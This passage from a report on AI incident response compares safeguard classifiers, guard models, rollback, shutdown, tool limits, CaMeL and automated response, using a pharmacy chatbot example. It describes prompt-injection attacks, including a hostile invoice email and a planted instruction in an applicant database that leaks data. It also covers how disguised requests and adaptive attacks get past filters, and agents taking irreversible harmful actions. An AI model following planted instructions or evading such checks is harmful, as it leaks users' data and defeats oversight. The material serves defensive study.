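Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and the function *σ* converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. The main model computes *h* anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores.

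The table compares the four designs. A "serious weakness" means an attack that got answers to more than five of the test questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Computing cost of the safeguards (older design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
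| One exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly uses much less compute, but the evidence that it is more robust is weaker. At the older design's rate, testers would have found about four serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, and there is about a 12% chance that they would have found one or none. Refusals also fell by less than the 87% (from 0.38% to 0.05%) that Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports, because the older design refused only 0.073% in the newer measurements.

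No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. The paid testers had not found one for the previous design either, but outside experts found one using automated tools and considerable effort.

These classifiers cover a narrow set of harms. When Anthropic introduced them on its live service, it said they were meant to address only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and to stop only universal jailbreaks. It now has classifiers for cybersecurity as well. If the pharmacies' chatbot ran on Claude, these classifiers would not protect customers from a wrong dose of painkiller.

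### Ready-made guard models

An operator without its own classifier can download a *guard model*, a language model trained to judge whether text is safe. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts, 145 of them newly written. Detection rates ranged from 54% to 91% across categories of published attacks, but only from 3% to 50% across the new categories. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate guard overall, judged 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones.

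Many of the new prompts set a harmful request in a business or research context and avoided obviously dangerous words. Young suspects that some developers had trained their guards on the public prompts, though the test cannot prove it. The way the prompts were labelled may also explain part of the drop. One example asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering (manipulating people into giving up information), which an honest employee might well want to know. The 3% figure comes from only 28 prompts. Even so, a published score is a poor guide to how a guard will perform on an operator's own traffic.

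Two of the guards answered the harmful request instead of judging it, in 13.6% and 11.1% of their responses. A user would not normally see these answers, but the software would have no verdict to act on. During an incident, the operator should set the software to block any exchange that does not receive a verdict.

The systematic review *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compared nine guards in 13 versions on security, efficiency and usefulness. Without a guard, nine kinds of attack succeeded against a small Llama 3 model 23.7% of the time on average. The most secure version, a GuardReasoner model that reasons about each incoming message, reduced this to 13.5%, but it was among the slowest and used a lot of memory. One version of another guard, SelfDefend, blocked 22% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

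No guard was best on every measure. Prompt Guard had the highest combined score because it was fast and lightweight and rarely blocked harmless requests, but it missed about 60% of the attacks. An operator facing a dangerous fault should look at the separate measures, because a combined score can hide poor security.

Classifiers wrongly blocked less when they had more context. WildGuard, another of the guards, blocked more than 10% of the harmless but dangerous-sounding requests when it read only the user's message, and fewer than 5% when it also read the reply. Anthropic's exchange classifier refused about half as much live traffic as the two separate classifiers.

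### How quickly a filter can be ready

If a suitable classifier is already running, staff can lower its threshold about as quickly as they can change a system prompt. If not, they can write a blocklist or have a general-purpose model answer a question about each message. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* recommends using a small model in this way to screen users' messages and tool results. Writing the question takes minutes, but someone also has to connect the screen to the chatbot, which is best done before an incident.

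This kind of screen is a reasonable stopgap. Sharma and colleagues compared their trained classifiers with a larger model given only instructions or examples. The trained classifiers stopped more attacks, added fewer refusals and cost less to run.

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how much protection a team could build from a few observed attacks. It used six kinds of jailbreak against three models and gave each defence one successful example of each kind. A language model generated up to 1,000 variations on each example. An input classifier retrained on these variations reduced the success rate of further attacks of the same kinds by 99.6%, and of altered versions by 93.6%, with only a small increase in refusals. Automatically written text patterns also worked well against the same kinds of attack, but much less well against altered versions.

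Another defence was a prompt, a short model-written reminder that the software added to each user message. Without the generated variations, the reminder worked better than the text patterns or the retrained classifier. More variations barely improved the reminder, while the success rate of attacks against the retrained classifier fell from about 12% to 1.3%. This supports using a prompt while staff have only a few examples, then replacing or supplementing it with a trained filter. But the attacks date from 2024, and the attackers did not adapt them to the new defences.

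Peng and colleagues caution that rapid response suits harms that build up over many exchanges. If a single answer, such as a wrong dose, can cause serious harm, fixing the filter afterwards is too late for the first victims.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports how long it takes to retrain a small guard model sold by Sangfor, a Chinese security company. Staff spend about two hours confirming a new threat and gathering at least 30 examples. Software then takes five hours to generate about 4,000 harmful and harmless examples, three hours to check and select them, and six hours to retrain the guard. The whole process takes 16 hours, or 24 if the guard needs a second stage of training. It took 40 to 90 hours when staff did the work by hand.

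Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed on an attack in a language that the models generating its examples handle poorly. It also handles only single requests and single exchanges, so it would not help against an attack that builds over a long conversation.

Retraining can reduce both missed detections and wrongful blocks, whereas changing the threshold reduces one at the expense of the other. For requests that facilitate gambling, retraining raised the guard's detection rate from 43% to 99% and cut wrongful blocks from 18% to 1.5%. The system also learned to detect misinformation that could cause physical harm, which is the threat most similar to the pharmacies' problem.

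*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a guard that finds new attacks on its own by looking for unusual inputs. The guard typically needed only two rounds of updates to adapt to a new kind of jailbreak. But when Ming and colleagues tried it on two kinds of misinformation, it never updated, because the text looked ordinary. Wrong advice about painkillers would probably look ordinary too, so the pharmacies would still need a person to notice the problem.

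Retraining a classifier in sixteen hours is fast, but it is a slow way to contain an emergency. A chatbot with no other protection that gave ten dangerous answers an hour would give 160 before the new classifier was ready. Anthropic plans for several speeds of response. Its 2025 report on safeguards lists real-time classifiers, offline monitoring and rapid response as separate parts of its plan.

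### When the model and the filter fail together

An attack succeeds only if the model and the filter both fail:

P(success) = P(model complies) × P(filter misses the answer, given that the model complied)

Suppose the model complies with 10% of attacks and the filter misses 10% of harmful answers. If the two fail independently, 1% of attacks succeed. But if 60% of the attacks that work on the model also get past the filter, 6% succeed.

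Wang and colleagues' results show how much it can matter when a model and its guard fail on the same attacks. On average, 23.7% of attacks succeeded against the unguarded model, and the best GuardReasoner version missed 28.0%. If the failures had been unrelated, about 6.6% of attacks would have succeeded against the two together, but 13.5% did. About three-quarters of that 13.5% comes from one attack, in which a program adapts its approach over several turns. It succeeded 91% of the time without the guard and 92% with it. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attackers also beat every filter they tested in most tasks.

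A filter is more likely to fail on the same attacks as the model if it works in the same way. Peng and colleagues got one kind of attack past their guard by adding a claim that the message was safe. The guard was a language model that still tended to follow instructions, so it had the same weakness as the model it protected.

Filters work better together when they use different evidence. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and an external classifier ranked attacks less similarly than two external classifiers did. Combining the probe with a small classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two external classifiers, and used less compute.

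An attacker who disguises a request to get past a filter may get a worse answer, because the disguise makes the task harder for the model. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% under one attack of the kind that got past Anthropic's older classifiers, and to 32% under another. The size of the drop varied, so attackers may find disguises that reduce the quality of answers less.

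The pharmacies' chatbot and classifier could fail together without any attacker. If the chatbot recommends a dangerous dose because a document lists it as safe, a classifier that consults the same document may approve the answer. A classifier that has no information on the correct dose may also approve it, since the reply reads like normal medical advice. The crude rule against stating any number of tablets or milligrams avoids both problems because it does not require information on which doses are safe.

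## Rollback, shutdown and limits on access and tools

Filters can fail because they have to classify text as dangerous or safe. Operators also have controls that don't depend on classifying text. They can restore an earlier model, switch off a feature, lock out some users, take tools away from an agent or close the service. Most of these controls work the same way whatever users type, but many of them disrupt legitimate users more than a prompt or filter does.

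### A graded range of restrictions

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists the options for a developer that offers its model through an API. The developer can restrict particular users, limit how often people use the model, limit what the model can do or what customers may use it for, or shut it down. It can also combine these measures, for example by cutting off most users while emergency services keep their access. The list includes filters on the model's output but not changes to the system prompt.

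O'Brien and colleagues recommend a low threshold for mild measures and a high one for severe measures such as a shutdown. Some failures happen too fast for people to decide how to respond. In 2012, faulty trading software cost Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. O'Brien and colleagues therefore describe a hypothetical API that shuts down automatically for all but a few essential users once customers mark more than 3% of answers as unsatisfactory. Such a trigger would do little for the pharmacies, because a customer who gets a confident answer with the wrong dose may be satisfied with that answer.

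Staff need to know in advance who has the authority to shut down a model. Any worker on Toyota's production line could pull a cord to stop work, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that AI companies consider sharing the power to shut down in a similar way. Under a more centralised sample plan from the Coalition for Secure AI, the incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, and the AI engineers carry it out and must consult the lawyers.

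### Returning to an earlier model

To roll back a model, the operator changes the service's configuration so that an earlier version answers requests. A company that rents its model, as the pharmacies do, can do this within minutes if the supplier still offers the old version. A company that runs its own model has to load the old version onto enough servers and move users to it without overloading those servers. OpenAI's rollback of the flattering ChatGPT update took about 24 hours.

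A rollback removes faults that an update introduced, but it does not fix a faulty document in the pharmacies' medicines database. It can still help the investigation, because if the chatbot keeps recommending dangerous doses after the rollback, the update was probably not the only cause.

Rolling back restores the old model's weaknesses, which can be serious. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran the same 949 prompt injection tests on agents built with different models. With no added defence, the attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and never against GPT-5.5. Most rollbacks go back only one version, so the difference should usually be smaller. An earlier version may also share the fault that prompted the rollback, so the pharmacies should test the old model on their list of medicine questions before switching to it.

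An operator can also route only some requests to a different model. O'Brien and colleagues describe a developer that learns someone has used its model to design a dangerous pathogen. Approved safety-critical customers keep the current model, and everyone else gets the previous generation until the developer fixes the problem. Routing by customer only requires a list of accounts. The pharmacies would want to route by topic, sending medicine questions to another model or a pharmacist. They would need a router that recognises medicine questions, and it would make the same kinds of mistake as a classifier.

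### Switching off features and suspending users

The right feature to disable depends on how the system works. The Coalition for Secure AI advises operators to quarantine the data source if a chatbot looks up documents, reset the memory if it remembers past conversations, and disable tools if it is an agent. The pharmacies could disconnect their medicines database within minutes, after copying it for the investigators. But the chatbot might then answer from what it learned in training, or treat the missing entry as a fact about the medicine, as models often did in Singh's tests of broken tools. Replacing the text box with buttons for opening hours and prescription collection would be more reliable, because customers could not ask about doses.

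Suspending users is quick and works well when a few identifiable people cause the harm. It would not help the pharmacies if honest customers were getting wrong doses. Banned users can open new accounts. O'Brien and colleagues also note that a developer may struggle to identify people who reach its model through another company's product.

Usage limits slow down attackers the operator has not identified. With a limit of five attempts a day, the attacker who needed 299 attempts in the earlier example would take 60 days instead of perhaps an hour, and staff would have time to notice. An attacker with 60 accounts could still finish in a day.

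A related option is to restart conversations after a set number of messages. O'Brien and colleagues list this as a way to limit what a model can do by reducing its memory. Restarting may also make a safe-mode prompt more reliable, since some models follow their system prompt less well as a conversation grows.

### Taking the service offline

An operator can shut a service down by refusing requests, withdrawing the model from sale or, in extreme cases, cutting power to the servers. The technical step can be quick, but operators are often slow to decide. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model that generated false information, after three days. xAI also took 16 hours to disable Grok after its faulty update.

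A shutdown stops all harm through the service, along with all of its benefits. In the earlier example of 10,000 daily customers, 40 of whom get a dangerous answer, a shutdown would prevent all 40 dangerous answers but deny an answer to the other 9,960 customers. That is 249 lost answers for each dangerous one prevented, compared with about 14 for the safe-mode prompt. The pharmacies might accept this for a few hours if customers can phone a branch instead. O'Brien and colleagues warn that shutting down a service people depend on in emergencies could itself cause deaths.

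### Limiting what an agent can do

An operator can restrict an agent's actions without shutting down the service. In *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun argue that operators must assume a model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. The aim is then to ensure that following one does little damage.

| Control | What the operator does | What it stops | What it breaks |
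|---|---|---|---|
| Revoking credentials | Cancels the keys or tokens with which the agent logs in to other services | Every action that needs them, including by someone who has stolen them | Any other software that shares them |
| Blocking outbound connections | Changes the network rules so that the agent can reach only approved addresses | Data going to an attacker's site | Live web search and outside services |
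| Removing a tool | Takes the tool off the model's list and makes the software reject calls to it | That kind of action | Every task that needs the tool |
| Requiring approval | Makes the software hold each sensitive action until a person accepts it | Actions that the person recognises as wrong | The speed of the agent, and the reviewer's working day |

According to Kovrr's *Agent Incident Response* (2026), a security vendor's blog post, a competent team can revoke tokens and cut outbound connections within minutes. Identifying the type of incident takes longer, and establishing what the agent had already done takes longest. Human approval is quick to switch on only if the developers have already built a way to pause an action and show it to someone for approval.

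Approval is the weakest of the four because it relies on a person's judgement, and people who approve one harmless action after another stop reading the requests. Reviewers also need to see the actual tool call, including the recipient and the full text, because the agent's description of it can be wrong.

In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) and its partners in the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK gave similar advice in joint guidance on adopting agents. They told organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency, as quoted in AutoKaam's *Five Eyes Guts Agentic Rollouts, Bleeds the Productivity Pitch*.

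### An email assistant that reads a hostile message

Suppose an assistant can search a manager's inbox, summarise messages and send replies. An attacker emails the manager an invoice that looks routine but contains an instruction to forward the latest contract to an outside address. When the manager asks for a summary of the day's messages, the assistant reads the invoice.

A safe-mode prompt might tell the assistant to ignore instructions in emails. If that works, no data leaks. If the assistant is deceived anyway, it finds the contract the email asks for and writes a tool call to send it.

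Now suppose that the operator has removed the assistant's ability to send email. The model can still be deceived and write the same call, but the contract stays in the mailbox because the software has no sending tool to run. The mail service would also reject the request, since the assistant's credentials only allow it to read.

Data leaks only if an attacker deceives the model and the data then gets out. A filter makes the second step less likely, but a persistent attacker can look for messages that the filter misses. If the model has no way to send data out, the data cannot leak, however often the attacker deceives it.

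This works only if every route out is closed. If the assistant can also open web pages, it could put the contract's text into the address of a page on the attacker's site. It might also leak the text through a calendar invitation or a comment in a shared document. Willison (2026) calls the combination that makes such leaks possible the *lethal trifecta*: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Removing any one prevents the leak, but the hostile message can still do other damage, such as getting the assistant to leave an urgent email out of its summary.

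### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

OpenAI offers the same idea as a setting called Lockdown Mode. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), the company introduced it for businesses, schools and healthcare organisations in February 2026 and started to extend it to personal accounts in June. It is for people who face unusual risks, such as executives and security teams, and OpenAI considers it unnecessary for most users.

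Lockdown Mode "deterministically disables" features that an attacker could use to extract data, so the protection does not depend on how the model behaves. For example, ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages, and no live request leaves the network that OpenAI controls. According to OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, the mode also turns off deep research (long investigations on the web), agent mode and file downloads. Users can no longer give network access to code that ChatGPT writes in its Canvas editor, and ChatGPT may also stop showing images in ordinary replies. Users can still upload files and generate images.

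OpenAI acknowledges that Lockdown Mode does not stop hostile instructions from reaching the model. They can still arrive in a stored web page or an uploaded file and make an answer wrong. The mode also does not affect ChatGPT's memory or network access in Codex, the company's coding agent. Someone who uses both products might wrongly assume that the setting protects both.

Connected apps are another gap. On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to outside services and actions that change data where these conflict with its protections. In an organisation's managed workspaces, it does not automatically turn off every app, and administrators have to choose which to allow. OpenAI advises them not to let ChatGPT write anything through an app if an attacker might see the result. Even reading through a trusted app carries some risk, because the app can supply sensitive data that an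 attacker then extracts by another route.

People with personal accounts can turn the mode off for a single chat. This makes it more convenient, but someone in a hurry can remove the protection just when a task involves an outside site. OpenAI gives no measured attack success rate with and without the mode, so the case for it rests on its design. The design gives good reason to expect the mode to stop leaks through the features it disables, but no reason to expect this for other features.

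### CaMeL: planning before reading

An email assistant that can't send email is of limited use. CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, lets an agent keep its tools but prevents untrusted text from controlling how the agent uses them.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who wants the assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about a meeting. CaMeL divides the work between two language models and a piece of ordinary software:

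1. The first model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the address and sends the reminder.
2. The second model reads the email and extracts the address. It has no tools, so it cannot act on anything the email tells it to do.
3. The software runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of data came from. Before it sends the reminder, it checks the address against a security rule. If the address came from an untrusted email and is not a known contact, it can ask the user for approval.

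A hostile email cannot add a step to the program, because the first model never reads it. It can still trick the second model into extracting the attacker's address instead of Bob's. An earlier two-model design by Willison had no defence against this. CaMeL's security rules are meant to catch it, but someone has to write and maintain them, and users who are asked for approval too often may accept every request.

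Such limits can greatly reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, the set of simulated tasks that Nasr and colleagues also used. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks when there was no attack. The developers' own system completed 59, though a small share of attacks succeeded against it. The developers had a rival product to promote and had to adapt CaMeL's code to run the test, so their figure may understate what CaMeL can do.

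Peters-Gill and colleagues tested the same agents with and without CaMeL, using five models on 112 professional tasks in which a coordinating agent gave work to four specialists. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Better models seem to write better plans, so this reduction may continue to shrink.

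Most failures happened because the agent had to commit to a plan before it saw any data. An ordinary agent that opens a file and finds it needs a second one can fetch it, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if the first model had planned for it. In other cases, a specialist agent returned data for the wrong dates because it had none for the right ones, and the program kept running despite the error.

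In separate tests that adapted AgentDojo for groups of agents, CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Nearly all of the reduction came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, although Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger, adaptive attacks might still succeed against it. They also ran CaMeL without any security rules, so their results do not account for the interruptions when users are asked for approval.

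All the attacks that still succeeded relied on one agent treating text from another as a request from its user. In a demonstration, a database of job applicants contained a planted instruction. The coordinating agent included a summary of the data in its message to a notification agent, which then sent the applicants' details to an outside address as well as to the intended colleague. Each agent had followed CaMeL's design. The researchers closed this gap by sending instructions and data between agents separately, after which no attack succeeded. The change reduced the completion rate for professional tasks by a further 3.2 percentage points on average.

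Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect in this way, because they normally decide each click after seeing the result of the previous one. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the first model write a plan with many alternative branches, such as what to do if a cookie notice appears. Their agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. Attackers could still influence which branch the agent took, for example by putting a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement to lead the agent to click through to a malicious site.

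CaMeL is best built before an incident, because developers have to describe the exact format of every tool's output so that the first model can write a program to handle results it will never see. An operator in the first hour of an emergency is better off removing the tool.

### AIR: automated incident response

People may take minutes to revoke an agent's access, and an agent can do a lot of damage in that time. In *AIR*, Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) tried to automate the response. A developer writes each rule in a simple three-part format. The *trigger* names a tool, the *check* describes an incident in ordinary language, and the *remediate* part says how to respond. In one example, the trigger is the tool that runs Python code, the check is whether the agent has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder, and the remedy is to delete the copy and confirm that no other sensitive files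 are exposed.

After each tool use, AIR's software selects the rules with a matching trigger. The agent's own language model then checks whether an incident has occurred. If so, it carries out the remedy, abandons the original task, and writes a new rule to block similar plans in future.

The researchers tested AIR on three kinds of agent, all using GPT-5. The totals below add up their results for each kind of risk.

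| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Repaired | Effective new rule written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | 567 | 542 | 122 of the 122 that were reversible | 535 |
| Does household tasks in a simulation | 143 | 143 | 134 | 138 |
| Uses a web browser | 47 | 44 | 43 | 43 |

These are high success rates, but the code agent's repairs cover only about a fifth of its incidents. In the other 445, the damage was irreversible, for example because the agent had posted a sensitive file online. AIR checks for incidents after the agent has acted, so it can limit further damage and prevent a repeat, but it cannot reverse some actions, such as sending an email.

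AIR's detection and repair together took 17 to 38 seconds on average, depending on the agent, and writing a new rule took another 36 to 94 seconds. Its checks slowed safe tasks by 40% to 44%. AIR raised no false alarms in 85 safe tasks, but the agent completed only eight of the 35 browser tasks among them, so much of that test is weak evidence about normal work.

The software decides when to run a check and can block a planned action, but detection, repair and the new rules all rely on the same language model that caused the incident. If a hostile document has led the model to treat a transfer as legitimate, it may make the same mistake when it checks the transfer. The tests used existing collections of risky tasks and did not include attackers who adapted to the rules. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that AIR depends on the quality of the agent's reasoning, and suggest passing uncertain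 cases to a person or a separate check.

An operator that doesn't have time to write rules can have a model write them. AIR detected between 85% and 96% of incidents with rules written by GPT-5. Some of the remedies were impossible, such as restoring a deleted file, so staff would need to review the rules before relying on them.

### Objections and replies

The main objection to strong controls is that people lose a service they need. O'Brien and colleagues expect this problem to grow as more businesses build on each model. Microsoft and Meta could withdraw Tay and Galactica easily because few other products relied on them. A company that shuts down a widely used model may break its customers' products and lose those customers to a less careful competitor, so it has a reason to delay a shutdown.

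In reply, they propose arranging a fallback in advance. Customers in safety-critical fields might switch to an earlier model, ordinary software or human staff, and contracts can exempt emergency restrictions from promises about uptime. Regulation and industry standards could reduce the competitive penalty. The proposal is convincing for the pharmacies, which still employ pharmacists, but less so for an organisation that has replaced the people who would have to take over. O'Brien and colleagues accept that in some areas, such as decisions about nuclear weapons, limiting the use of AI from the start may be safer than depending on a fallback.

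A second objection is that an operator cannot restrict copies it does not control. Once a developer has published a model's weights, or a thief has stolen them, anyone with the weights and the right hardware can run the model without the developer's restrictions. O'Brien and colleagues offer no remedy for copies already in circulation, but they recommend stronger security and suggest that developers consider alternatives to publishing the weights. The objection matters most for dangerous knowledge, because a user cut off from one service can turn to a copy. It matters much less for the pharmacies, because taking their own chatbot offline would stop it from giving customers wrong doses.

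### The controls compared

The resistance ratings in this table are rough because they are based on tests with different models, attackers and tasks. The speeds are for controls that the operator has prepared in advance, unless otherwise noted.

| Control | Speed | Where it takes effect | Resistance to a determined attacker | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-mode prompt | Minutes | Inside the model, which may not follow it | Low: adaptive attacks usually succeed | More refusals, by an amount that varies widely between models |
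| Filter | Minutes to adjust; about 16 hours to retrain in one company's system | In a separate check on the model's input, output or internal state | Low to high: adaptive attackers beat most published filters, but the best ones took experts many hours | Wrongly blocked requests, from under 0.1% of traffic with the best filters to far more with others |
| Rollback | Minutes for a rented model; about a day for ChatGPT | In the setting that selects the model | That of the older model, which may be lower | Loss of the newer model's improvements |
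| Tool limits | Minutes | In the software, accounts and network around the model | High for the actions they remove; none for other harms | Loss of every task that needs the tool |
| Shutdown | Minutes once someone decides, though past decisions took 16 hours to three days | At the service itself | Complete for that service; none for copies elsewhere | Loss of the whole service |
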